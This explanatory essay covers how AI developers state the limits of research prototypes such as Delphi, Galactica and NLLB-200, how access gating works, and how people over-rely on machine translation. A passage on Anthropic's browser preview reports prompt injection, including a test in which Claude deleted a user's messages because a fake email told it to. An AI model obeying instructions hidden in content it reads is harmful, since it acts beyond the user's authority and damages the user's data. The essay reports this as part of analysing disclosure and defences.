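# Disclosing the limits of AI research prototypes to users, and how people rely on machine translation

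## What is a research prototype, and what counts as disclosing its limits?

A research prototype is a working system that its developer releases for people to study or try out, without promising that it is fit for real use. Developers of artificial intelligence often release such systems, which they also call previews, demos, trials or experimental models. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview". Lesser-known examples include Delphi, a program that judged moral questions, and GCtranslate, a translation tool for Canadian public servants.

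People who try a prototype may act on its output, some of which is wrong. Developers therefore publish statements about what the system does badly and which uses to avoid, and many also restrict who may use it. Disclosure here means any such statement that a user could find, whether it is a red banner above a text box or a clause deep inside a contract.

### Why developers release systems they know to be unreliable

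Developers usually release a research prototype to find its faults. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it asked for feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses, and published a list of known faults that began with "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It also hoped to hear about problems it had not noticed, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for people who reported them.

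Developers cannot anticipate everything users will do with a system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this reason in August 2025 when it let 1,000 paying subscribers try a tool that lets Claude operate a web browser. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, internal testing cannot reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the malicious content they encounter. The tool has since left the preview stage, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes how the company now trains Claude on a library of attacks drawn partly from real-world use. The same reasoning applies to much shorter trials. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes a small group of customers who get a new model days before everyone else and look for the places where it breaks.

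Users also supply data. The *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2024) of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, list "research prototypes" among the services they cover. Unless it specifies otherwise, Ai2 may train its models on whatever people type into those services.

Release can also let outsiders scrutinize a model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the 2024 proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes staged release, in which auditors and expert testers may get a model before the public does, so that they can study how people use it and what harm it might do. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places staged release on a six-level scale of access, from fully closed to fully open. Every level involves a trade-off, because closed systems limit some risks but concentrate power with the developer.

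Releasing a research preview can also attract attention. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reported at the time that one million people signed up for ChatGPT within about a week, though OpenAI's announcement did not give publicity as a motive. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced another "low-key research preview" and jokingly promised to name it better than ChatGPT "in case it takes off", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog. When a preview does become popular, a warning written for curious testers has to serve a very large public.

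### Where a developer can state the limits

Disclosure starts with a prototype's name and label. Microsoft uses four labels for the AI models in its online services (experimental, preview, generally available and default) and advises against using models with the first two in "production", meaning real work as opposed to testing. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* sets out a shorter scale, in which a research preview is an early feature that is likely to change and a beta feature is "stable enough for regular use". The two companies' scales do not match, and Microsoft's own page is inconsistent. It introduces preview models as "also referred to as experimental models" and then lists the two as separate types.

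A "preview" label does not depend on reliability alone, so it does not necessarily mean that a system is often wrong. Microsoft offers Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model, as a preview, and leaves it off by default because Anthropic keeps the data that users send.

The access form comes next, if the system has one. Anthropic used a waiting list for its browser tool, asked for testers whose set-ups were not "safety-critical or otherwise sensitive", and advised them to avoid sites that involve financial, legal or medical information. Microsoft lets each customer's administrators decide which staff can use preview models. Both are forms of access gating, which means restricting who can use a system by waiting list, application, licence or employer network. A form also lets the developer disclose limits when users are probably paying attention, because they want access.

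A click-through agreement is a set of terms that a user must accept by ticking a box or clicking a button before using the system. Ai2 attaches such agreements to some of its tools. The examples it gives concern data, such as whether Ai2 may publish a user's inputs for research, and not the accuracy of the output.

Once the system is running, the developer can place a notice beside the output. A general warning is the same for every output, like the reminder under many chat windows that the system can make mistakes, so it doesn't help the user decide which output to doubt. An output-specific signal indicates the likely quality of a particular output. For example, a translation program might flag a single sentence as doubtful and leave the rest of the page unmarked.

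Many users never open the terms of use, which set the conditions for using a service and usually limit the provider's liability. OpenAI and Microsoft both treat use of the service as agreement to the terms, and Microsoft does so even when the person has not logged in. Ai2 goes further and takes use of its site as a sign of the user's "prior review, understanding, and acceptance" of the terms. Ai2 states frankly in these terms that its services are "not intended to be accurate or reliable, but rather as research tools". This statement is in the fifth section, under a heading about user content, after a sentence about who owns the outputs.

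The model card is the form of disclosure furthest from the user. It is a document published with a model that describes the model's intended uses, test results and limits. Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024) refer readers to these cards for more information. A researcher choosing a model may well open one, but someone asking a question in a chat window has little reason to, so the most detailed account of a system's limits may be where ordinary users are least likely to look.

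### Informing, forbidding and protecting

A sentence in any of these places may inform the user, forbid certain uses or protect the developer from liability. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) do all three within a few paragraphs. They inform users that output may be inaccurate. They forbid using output about a person to make decisions that materially affect that person, such as those on credit, housing or employment. And they protect OpenAI by offering the service "as is" and capping its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous twelve months.

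OpenAI's terms address relying on output as a sole source of truth twice. In the section on accuracy, OpenAI says users "should not rely" on output in this way, which reads as advice. In the disclaimer of warranties, written in capitals, users agree that they "will not rely" on it in this way. That is a commitment by the user, which OpenAI could cite if the user later complained of a loss.

Microsoft's (2025) terms for its chatbot, Copilot, include a clause that begins "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." The clause also says that Copilot can make mistakes, warns against relying on it for important advice and places the risk on the user. The first sentence makes more sense as protection for Microsoft than as information for users. The same document covers shopping through Copilot and tells users to check its answers before they "make decisions or act", advice that would be pointless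 if Copilot were only for entertainment. An earlier version of the clause, in Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, went further and told users not to seek "advice of any kind". Microsoft has since confirmed that the entertainment wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes*.

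The different purposes call for different wording. A developer worried about liability has reason to write broadly, to cover every possible failure. A user deciding whether to act on an answer needs a narrower statement of which errors are likely, on what material, and with what consequences. *Using new language technologies and machine translation*, from Canada's federal Translation Bureau, comes closer to this. It recommends free online translation tools only if the information is not protected or classified, the subject is not specialised, an error would have no consequences, and the text will either stay private or be professionally revised first. Although the Bureau promotes its own services on the same page, an office worker could apply these conditions to a particular document, which they could not do with a warning like "at your own risk".

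### Reliance, and how it differs from trust

Reliance means acting on a system's output. Researchers measure it by what people do, whereas they measure trust by what people say. The vocabulary comes from older research on automation, in which Parasuraman and Riley distinguished in 1997 between misuse (relying too much) and disuse (relying too little), as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts. For a single output there are four possibilities:

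| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

People's reliance on a system often doesn't match their trust in it. They also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025), and Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. A survey in which users report less trust after reading a warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning changed their behavior.

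Counting only one cell of the table can mislead too. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right, and a user accepts them all. The user has over-relied ten times. Now suppose a warning makes the same user nervous enough to reject 20 outputs at random. On average, 18 of those will be right and two wrong. Over-reliance falls from ten cases to eight, but under-reliance rises from none to 18, so the user now makes 26 errors instead of ten. The warning has made the user more cautious but no better at telling good output from bad. Raees and Papangelis therefore adopt a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, which requires a person to be able to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

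Few experiments directly measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and kept only 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 used a sequential design, in which people typically answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. This design suits translation poorly because people who cannot read the original text cannot give a first answer.

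The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) illustrates this with community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, so the chatbot has only failed to help. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose. But this difference depends on the user having another source of information. A traveller who rejects a correct translation of a warning sign may have none.

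### Machine translation as a test case

Machine translation is translation by software, whether a dedicated translation model or a general language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from 2021 that it had more than a billion users and that 99.97% of them were not professional translators. Specialists judge the output on fluency, which is how well formed the text is in the target language, and adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning it carries. Current systems have learned from enormous quantities of well-formed text and build sentences out of words that are likely to follow one another, so a translation tends to read smoothly even where it gets the meaning wrong.

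Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested how this affects users in a study of 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor read Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two photographs matched the message. In one message, the writer described stepping on letters and signs in many languages, so the correct photograph showed a decorated floor. The faulty translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", and the wrong photograph showed a wall of handwritten notes. A reader could detect this mistake only by comparing the English with the Spanish, which takes some knowledge of both languages. Visitors who knew no Spanish failed to notice errors of any kind, including clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted when the researchers checked their materials.

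Users of machine translation cannot check the source text when they read a foreign web page, or the output when they send a message abroad. Many resort to backtranslation, translating the output back into the source language and comparing it with the original.

All this makes machine translation a hard test for any statement of limits, which may not reach users or may not change what they do. Carpuat and colleagues observe that translation is increasingly hidden inside other tools and websites, where readers may not know that software has translated the text or that its developer has published a warning. Even when a warning reaches users, they may have little choice but to rely on the output. Xiao and colleagues found that people who didn't know Spanish often relied on poor translations because they had no way to assess them and no alternative, not because they believed them to be correct.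 Telling such people that the output may be wrong adds little to what they already suspect. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) describes a warning as only an initial signal, and users still have to know what to do next.

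## How do developers tell users that a prototype is unreliable?

Delphi is a good example because its developer, Ai2, rewrote the warnings several times within months, and outsiders quoted many of the versions. The program predicts people's moral judgments of everyday situations. Ai2 put it on a website called Ask Delphi on 14 October 2021, alongside a research paper. Visitors typed in a situation, such as "ignoring a phone call from my boss", clicked "Ponder" and got a short verdict, in this case that it was bad.

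### What Delphi was and how often it was right

Delphi is a neural network that learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments on everyday situations. Some of the situations came from Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they have behaved badly. According to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021), the judgments came from paid online crowdworkers, whom the researchers had told to answer according to what they thought were the moral norms of the United States. Visitors could describe a situation or ask a yes-or-no question. At first, they could also have Delphi compare two situations and pick the more acceptable one.

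The researchers reported that Delphi was 92.1% accurate. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, scored 52.3%, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022). The researchers got Delphi's figure by asking crowdworkers to judge each of its answers, so an answer counted as accurate if people much like the original annotators found it acceptable. This is a reasonable test of whether Delphi had learned the pattern in its data, but a visitor can infer much less from it about the answer to their own question.

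GeekWire reported that Delphi's accuracy fell to a little over 80% on visitors' questions, and that the site received three million unique queries in a few weeks. Someone who had seen only the laboratory figure would have expected about one bad answer in 13, but the rate was nearly one in five. If that rate held for all three million queries, Delphi gave close to 600,000 bad answers. Many visitors were trying to provoke bad answers, so people with sincere questions may have received fewer of them, but GeekWire's figure does not separate the two groups.

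### From one disclaimer to three checkboxes

Within days, people were posting Delphi's worst answers on social media. The Verge found that Delphi approved of a white supremacist slogan and rated being straight as "more morally acceptable than being gay". Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) described a user who asked about a white man walking towards you at night and was told "It's okay". When the user asked the same about a black man, Delphi gave a racist answer. Delphi also approved of genocide if a user added that it made everybody happy.

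According to the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, Ai2 first billed Delphi as a "moral machine" but added a disclaimer to the site within days. Soon afterwards, it made visitors tick three boxes before they could ask anything.

The wording of Delphi's disclaimers changed over time. The Verge quoted a notice that the program was "intended to study the promises and limitations of machine ethics". Futurism quoted one that called Delphi a beta version and told people not to use it "for advice, or to aid in social understanding of humans". The terms behind the three checkboxes, which came with version 1.0.4, stated that the purpose was to investigate "the promises and more importantly, the limitations of modeling people's moral judgments". According to Allen and Karlan, the terms also made clear that users could still prompt Delphi into offensive statements.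 By January 2022, Nautilus reported, every answer came with a note that Delphi's responses were "automatically extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers" and might be inappropriate or offensive.

These notices became more useful. The earliest described what the researchers hoped to learn, which didn't help visitors much. The later line beside each answer told them where the answers came from, and they could draw conclusions from that. A reader in Sri Lanka, for instance, might rightly suspect that American crowdworkers know little about local manners. *Can machines learn morality?*, the July 2022 reissue of the Delphi paper by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, reported that Delphi classed eating with the left hand in Sri Lanka as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

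But the line didn't mention that small changes of wording could flip the verdict, which was the fault that mattered most to someone with a sincere question. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, Delphi labelled practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It labelled torturing a cat in secret cruel, but okay "if others don't see it". When Allen and Karlan tried Christmas presents for one's own children, it labelled spending $15 million okay and spending $15 billion wasteful.

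A warning about offensive answers covers the errors that people notice most easily, such as an endorsement of genocide. A visitor who asks whether to stop speaking to a parent may get a plausible "It's okay" and have no reason to suspect that another phrasing would have produced the opposite answer. Allen and Karlan worried that ordinary users who weren't trying to break Delphi might not find its flaws and might be more inclined to grant it moral authority. A suggestion to ask the question twice, in different words, would have helped these users more than a warning about offensive answers.

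The effect of the checkboxes is hard to separate from other changes Ai2 made to the program at the same time. It added filters to correct the output and removed the feature for comparing two situations. Between versions 1.0 and 1.0.4, Delphi also stopped generating condemnations of people who violently mash potatoes to feed their children, a popular example among early visitors. If fewer embarrassing answers circulated afterwards, the filters could be the reason, even if nobody read the terms.

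### What surrounded the warnings

Much of the site's design worked against the notices. Ai2 had named the program after the most famous oracle of ancient Greece. Each answer also came with a link to share it on Twitter, which encouraged visitors to show its verdicts to people who had never ticked the boxes.

Ai2's own descriptions of Delphi also mixed confidence with caution. *Delphi* (2021), the paper released with the website, opens by asking what it would take "to teach a machine to behave ethically" and credits the program with "strong moral reasoning capabilities". The Verge complained that the paper "ricochets back and forth between confidence and caveats". In December, after the site had added its disclaimers, Ai2's *Newsletter* (2021) still introduced Delphi as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes". Although the newsletter also called Delphi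 an early investigation, a reader who learned of it there would have expected advice on any subject, then found a notice on the site asking them not to take advice from it.

In an otherwise friendly article, GeekWire concluded that Ai2 had presented Delphi in a way that led many people outside AI research to think it was meant to replace human judgment. Ai2 had intended the demo mainly for AI researchers, and told GeekWire that it was changing how it reviewed programs before releasing them to the public. According to Allen and Karlan, the team also admitted in a blog post that it had made mistakes, and said it had not expected people to work so hard at exposing Delphi's limits. Allen and Karlan thought that anyone who even vaguely remembered Tay, the chatbot Microsoft withdrew within 24 hours in 2016 because of its racist and sexist tweets, should have foreseen the trouble.

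### Could any disclaimer have been enough?

Karlan told Futurism that however many disclaimers Ai2 added, "people are going to see 'Delphi says X'" and those who knew little about AI would think the statement had moral authority. He thought the moral language made Delphi's output more dangerous than other kinds of generated text. Karlan offered no data for his prediction about readers, though researchers have since run relevant experiments on warnings.

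The researchers replied that the critics had misunderstood the project. Liwei Jiang, who led the work, told Futurism that Delphi "is not built to give people advice" and called it a research prototype. Yejin Choi, the senior researcher, told GeekWire that seeing Delphi as a new moral authority was "an irrational response". She said people deal with one another in ethically informed ways all the time without becoming authorities over each other, and compared training Delphi to teaching a child right from wrong.

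Choi argues that Delphi has no claim to authority. Karlan would agree, but he is answering a partly different question, and argues that some readers will treat it as an authority anyway. If he is right, calling their response irrational doesn't help them, and a developer who expects that response should design for it.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, raise a different objection. They quote the demo's notice that outputs "should not be used for advice for humans" only in a footnote, because their argument does not depend on it. Ai2 described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, one that reports what people think is right. Talat and colleagues answer that a program which replies "It's wrong" is making a moral judgment, whatever its makers intend, and so creates and reinforces norms. A more accurate Delphi would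 not solve this, since it would only reproduce the average opinion more faithfully. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share. Moral views improve when people argue with the majority, which they cannot do when the majority's view reaches them as an average.

Jiang and colleagues answered this in the 2022 version of their paper by comparing Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981. The survey reports which opinions are most common, and nobody accuses the people who run it of endorsing those opinions. They argued that Delphi's answers can be read the same way. Claiming that everyone ought to follow those answers would require a further argument, which they did not make. They added that Delphi "should not be used as an independent moral authority or source of ethical advice".

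Comparing Delphi to a survey fits what the researchers meant, but it fits what visitors saw much less well. A survey gives the question, the country and the share of people who chose each answer. Delphi gave a single verdict, worded like a person's own opinion. If it had replied that most American crowdworkers would probably call something rude, visitors could have shared the reply on Twitter without losing the caveat. Jiang and colleagues were aware of this gap. Their open questions include whether machines could learn to express uncertainty or to report how moral opinions divide. They also acknowledged that people tend to read intentions into model-generated text, and gave this as a reason for their warnings.

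In the 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe the program more exactly than the first paper did. They call it a system "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants" and specify that the participants were mainly educated, white crowdworkers. That description would have made a good notice to users in October 2021. They report 92.8% accuracy on unseen examples from the Norm Bank, against 79.5% for GPT-4, a much later model than GPT-3.

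The journal version also shows how opening Delphi to the public helped Ai2 improve it. The researchers selected 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender or other social identities, and had at least three people check Delphi's answer to each. They then retrained the model on the corrections. To measure bias, they combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people and counted how often the model's answers did not affirm that a group had a right. Retraining reduced these failures from 1.3% of cases to 0.7%. The 2022 version had already reported this retraining, but the journal version adds a second system, which breaks a situation into parts, compares Delphi's verdicts on them with ten moral rules such as "do not kill", and checks for contradictions. It did 3.7% better on morally charged trick questions from the demo and 2% worse on ordinary ones. It can also show which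 rules and sub-judgments led to a particular answer, so a user can inspect them.

In 2022 Jiang and colleagues wrote that people should not use Delphi as a source of ethical advice. In 2025 they wrote that it "certainly is not ready" to guide everyday ethical decisions, and left it to theorists and society to debate whether a successor might one day give such advice. The later wording is less reassuring because it describes a stage of development rather than limiting the system's purpose. It is also closer to how the critics had read the project from the beginning.

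### Four releases from 2022

Meta had similar trouble twice in the year after Delphi. In August 2022 it opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot, to adults in the United States. Before chatting, users had to acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment only and was likely to make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke such statements on purpose. Within days journalists had published conversations in which the bot repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and said that Donald Trump was still president. Meta's warning was unusually candid, since most developers write only that a system "may" go wrong, but it didn't tell users how to recognise an untrue statement.

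In November Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific text, and took the public demo down after three days. Meta had warned visitors on the website that language models can invent things, that the output could sound authentic and confident while being wrong, and, in capitals, that they should never follow a model's advice without verifying it. On the same website, Meta advertised Galactica as a tool for summarising academic literature, writing encyclopedia articles and solving mathematical problems. Visitors soon had it writing about the history of bears in space. Scientists could hardly follow the warning and still use the tool as advertised, because verifying a summary of the literature means reading the literature, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

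OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica. Its announcement advertised a chatbot that could admit its mistakes, then listed known faults lower on the page. One was that the model might claim not to know an answer, then get it right when the question was slightly reworded. Ai2's line beside each answer had not mentioned this kind of fault.

The opening screen of the chat window had a shorter list of warnings: ChatGPT might occasionally give incorrect information, might occasionally produce harmful instructions or biased content, and knew little about events after 2021. Only the last of these helps a user decide which answers to doubt. Someone asking about the 2022 World Cup could tell that the question fell outside what the model knew, whereas the other two warnings apply equally to every answer. The words "research preview" were even less helpful, because they indicated that the release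 was provisional but not what was wrong with it.

Meta's translation model NLLB-200, from July 2022, had the most specific statement of the four. The model translates between 200 languages, many of which had little or no machine translation before. In its model card, Meta calls NLLB-200 a research model, not released for production use. The model learned from general text and is not intended for specialised material such as medical or legal documents. Meta trained it on passages of up to 512 tokens (fragments of words, so roughly a page of English), and quality may drop on longer passages. Meta also says that the model is not meant for translating whole documents and that nobody should present its output as a certified translation.

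A hospital manager who read this card would know not to use the model for discharge instructions. But the card addresses machine translation researchers, and Meta's publicity gave everyone else a different impression. When it announced the model, Meta presented the research as a way to improve translation on Facebook and Instagram, and Wikipedia's editors could use the model to translate articles. Those are real uses, no matter how carefully the people involved had checked the quality. An editor using Wikipedia's translation tool had no particular reason to look for a research document that advised against production use.

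### What current notices tell users

Developers still differ in how much they explain. The table compares six notices that companies have attached to their systems in recent years. One is Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which govern a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Another is a Microsoft notice that users must accept before they can download a medical research model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

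| Notice | Where it stands | What it tells users about failures | Uses it rules out or advises against |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms of use | Contract | Output may be inaccurate | Decisions about a person's credit, housing or employment |
| Anthropic's browser preview | Announcement and waiting list | Websites may contain malicious content | Safety-critical set-ups; financial, legal and medical sites |
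| *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* | Contract for the model | Nothing in the clause on use | Commercial work, training other models, clinical purposes, professional advice |
| Microsoft's Copilot terms | Contract | Copilot can make mistakes | Relying on it for important advice |
| Microsoft's medical model on Hugging Face | Gate before the download | Nobody has established how well it performs in clinical use | Any clinical use |
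| Ai2's terms and guidelines | Contract and a separate page | Detailed answers can still be wrong | Replacing professional advice or human decisions |

Both medical examples forbid clinical use, but Microsoft's notice is more informative than Google's. Google lists its ban with bans on commercial work and on training other models. Those two protect Google's business, and the clause doesn't explain that the clinical ban has a different reason. Microsoft adds that "performance for clinical use has not been established". This tells a doctor that the evidence is missing, which is more useful than a warning that the model might be wrong. The doctor also sees the notice when deciding whether to download the model. Both companies are addressing researchers, so neither restriction contradicts the offer beside it.

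Anthropic's browser preview was similarly consistent, because finding new attacks was part of its stated purpose. Microsoft's terms for Copilot were inconsistent because they described the chatbot as entertainment but also covered shopping through it.

After its experience with Delphi, Ai2 now has one of the frankest sets of terms. It says its services are not intended to be reliable and warns that outputs can contain errors even when their "level of detail or specificity" makes them look accurate. This warning is more useful than a reminder that AI makes mistakes, because it names the feature that misleads people. A similar warning about fluency would suit machine translation, where readers tend to assume that smooth text is faithful to the original. But Ai2 softens this warning by telling users twice in the same section that AI is becoming more accurate, reliable and safe. That may be true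 of the field, but it doesn't help someone who has received a wrong answer.

Ai2's separate guidelines are less informative. They contain a long list of disallowed uses in seven groups, most of which concern bad behaviour, such as fraud, phishing, harassment and political manipulation. The list has little to do with where the models fail, and a well-meaning person could read all of it without learning which questions to avoid. The guidelines do exempt scientific research from these bans, and they warn all users that "no outputs should be accepted at face value".

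Users who took that instruction literally would have to check everything, and in many cases they would do better to skip the tool. A tenant who has used a translation model to read a letter cannot follow the instruction at all, because they don't know the language the letter is written in.

### What makes a disclosure informative

Developers can test whether a warning is specific by asking if it would fit a completely different product. "Can make mistakes" is true of a chatbot, a translation model, a weather forecast or an encyclopedia, so users learn nothing about the particular system from it. NLLB-200's limits on subject and length would make no sense for most other systems. Specific limits also help users recognize which of their texts are affected, because they can see whether a text is a legal contract or 40 pages long even if they can't judge the translation.

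Specific wording still has to use terms that the reader knows. Few people can estimate how much text 512 tokens is, so a notice on a public website would have to give the length in pages or paragraphs. A developer that publishes an accuracy figure should also explain which questions it comes from, and replace it when real use gives a worse one. For Delphi, Ai2 displayed the 92.1% from its own test more prominently than the roughly 80% from the public site.

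Within weeks of the launch, Ai2 knew enough to write a much better notice for Delphi. It could have told visitors that the program tries to predict how American crowdworkers would judge a situation, and that people disagreed with nearly one in five of its answers to the public. It could also have said that rewording a question might change the verdict, and suggested that visitors try it, which takes about ten seconds. This notice would have been no longer or harder to understand than three checkboxes of terms.

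Rewording a question might not have exposed a prejudice that runs through the training data, and a visitor who got the same verdict three times might have trusted it more than they should. Lists of unsuitable uses have a similar weakness, because readers may assume that any use not listed is safe. Meta's model card for NLLB-200 warns against translating medical and legal texts, but a casual message in a language with little training data may be translated less accurately than a contract in French. The developer can fix this only by measuring quality separately for each language and kind of text, and showing users the result where they choose a language.

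## What does restricting access add to a warning?

Even a specific warning works only if users read it and act on it. Restricting access doesn't depend on this, because people without access can't ask the system for advice. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a tightly controlled version, in which the developer keeps the AI software on its own servers and people use it through an online interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea as letting the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Most forms of gating give the developer only some of these powers.

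### How each form of gating works

A waiting list limits how many people meet an error before the developer finds it. When Anthropic used one for its browser tool, it already knew about a serious weakness called prompt injection, where Claude may follow instructions hidden in websites or emails as if they came from the user. In one test, Claude deleted a user's messages without asking because a fake email from an employer told it to. Deliberate attacks succeeded in 23.6% of tests without safety measures and in 11.2% with them. Users can do little with a warning about instructions they can't see, but the waiting list capped the number of people at risk. Anthropic widened access after strengthening the defences, according to its *Prompt injection defenses*. A waiting list does much less to select suitable users, because the people who join are keen but not necessarily knowledgeable.

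Staff who review applications for access can select users for their knowledge. OpenAI reviews applications for Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity tools. Approved security teams get models that refuse fewer requests, which they need because looking for flaws in your own software resembles preparing to attack someone else's. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills and the work they plan to do. Individuals must be at least 18, and a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI described its access scheme for an earlier model as "identity and trust-based" in *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*. If OpenAI knows who a user is, it can exclude that user for breaking its rules. It also forbids approved organisations from passing their access on to customers.

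Some application forms involve no review. Hugging Face lets anyone who publishes a model put it behind a request form, and mentions early research models as a common use. By default, the site approves every request as soon as the user shares some personal information, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. The publisher gets a name for each download but doesn't learn whether that person knows what the model does badly. To find out, the publisher has to switch to manual approval and read the requests.

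Restrictions by age, country or subscription are easy to apply but reveal little about what a user understands. In January 2026 Google opened Project Genie, which generates a small virtual world that the user can walk around in, to adults in the United States who paid for its AI Ultra plan. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) call it an "experimental research prototype" and warn that its worlds may not obey real-world physics and that characters can be hard to control. Google evidently didn't expect the restrictions to replace a warning, because its *Get started with Project Genie* also tells these subscribers that actions may not work as expected.

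A company may restrict a system by country for reasons unrelated to how well it works. According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*, Meta bars companies and individuals based in the European Union from using its Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text. Meta gives "regulatory uncertainties" as the reason. Europeans may still use products that companies outside the EU build with the same models, which would make no sense if Meta thought the models too unreliable for Europeans.

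Developers can also invite testers, which lets them choose people for their expertise and ask them for detailed feedback. Google did this with Genie 3, the model behind its Project Genie prototype. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a "limited research preview" for a small group of academics and creators, about six months before Google offered the prototype to subscribers. An employer can similarly limit a tool to its own staff, as in the departmental trial of GCtranslate in Canada. One drawback of inviting testers is that a developer may choose people who use the system much as the developer expects.

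Requiring people to accept a licence is a weaker gate when they then download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. The licence for Meta's Llama models comes with an acceptable use policy that forbids, for example, using Llama to operate an electricity grid. But Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* states that Meta cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out, so it has no direct way of noticing a breach. It relies on each developer to pass the terms on. Anyone who distributes a product built on Llama must include a copy of the licence and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". Users can learn from these words which model they are dealing with, but not what it does badly.

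Staged release combines several of these forms over time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms between releases. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected organisations and a hosted system, because the developer can then update or shut down every instance with little disruption. A fault found at that stage is likely to have harmed fewer people. The approach fails if the restricted stage ends too soon. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, but Solaiman notes that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.

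### Unreliable systems and dangerous ones

Anthropic restricted its browser tool because it wasn't yet safe to depend on. The best-known restrictions of 2026 exist instead because the models are so capable that some people could do great harm with them. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers found them.

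The US government has since become involved in restricting access. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took two newer models offline in June to comply with a US order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore one of them, Mythos 5, for a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. On the same day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

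The two reasons are almost completely separate in the case of Mythos 5.2, from November. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public. The difference, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is that Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos must pass verification, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Mythos scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards. The restricted version is therefore at least as reliable as the public one.

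Developers still restrict some systems because they are unreliable, as Project Genie shows, but they restrict others to prevent misuse, so users can no longer infer much from the restriction itself. Someone who has waited months for approval might even take it as a mark of quality and check the output less carefully. The two reasons also call for different questions on the application form. To prevent misuse, a developer needs to know whether applicants are honest and who employs them. It also needs to know whether they can recognise a wrong answer if it wants to prevent over-reliance, since an honest security engineer may still accept a faulty analysis.

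### Do limits stay attached when people reuse a system?

Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model within weeks of announcing it in February 2023, although supporters of gating often assume that the developer's conditions stay with the system. Meta had offered the weights only to researchers it approved. The model leaked one week after Meta began taking requests, according to The Verge Today's *Meta AI language model LLaMA leak online misuse*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported at the time that someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan and that it had spread quickly. In June two US senators asked Meta how it was responding to the model's "unrestrained availability", in a letter that Senator Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*. Meta could not recall the copies. It has made later Llama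 models broadly available under its licence, so approval is no longer the main barrier.

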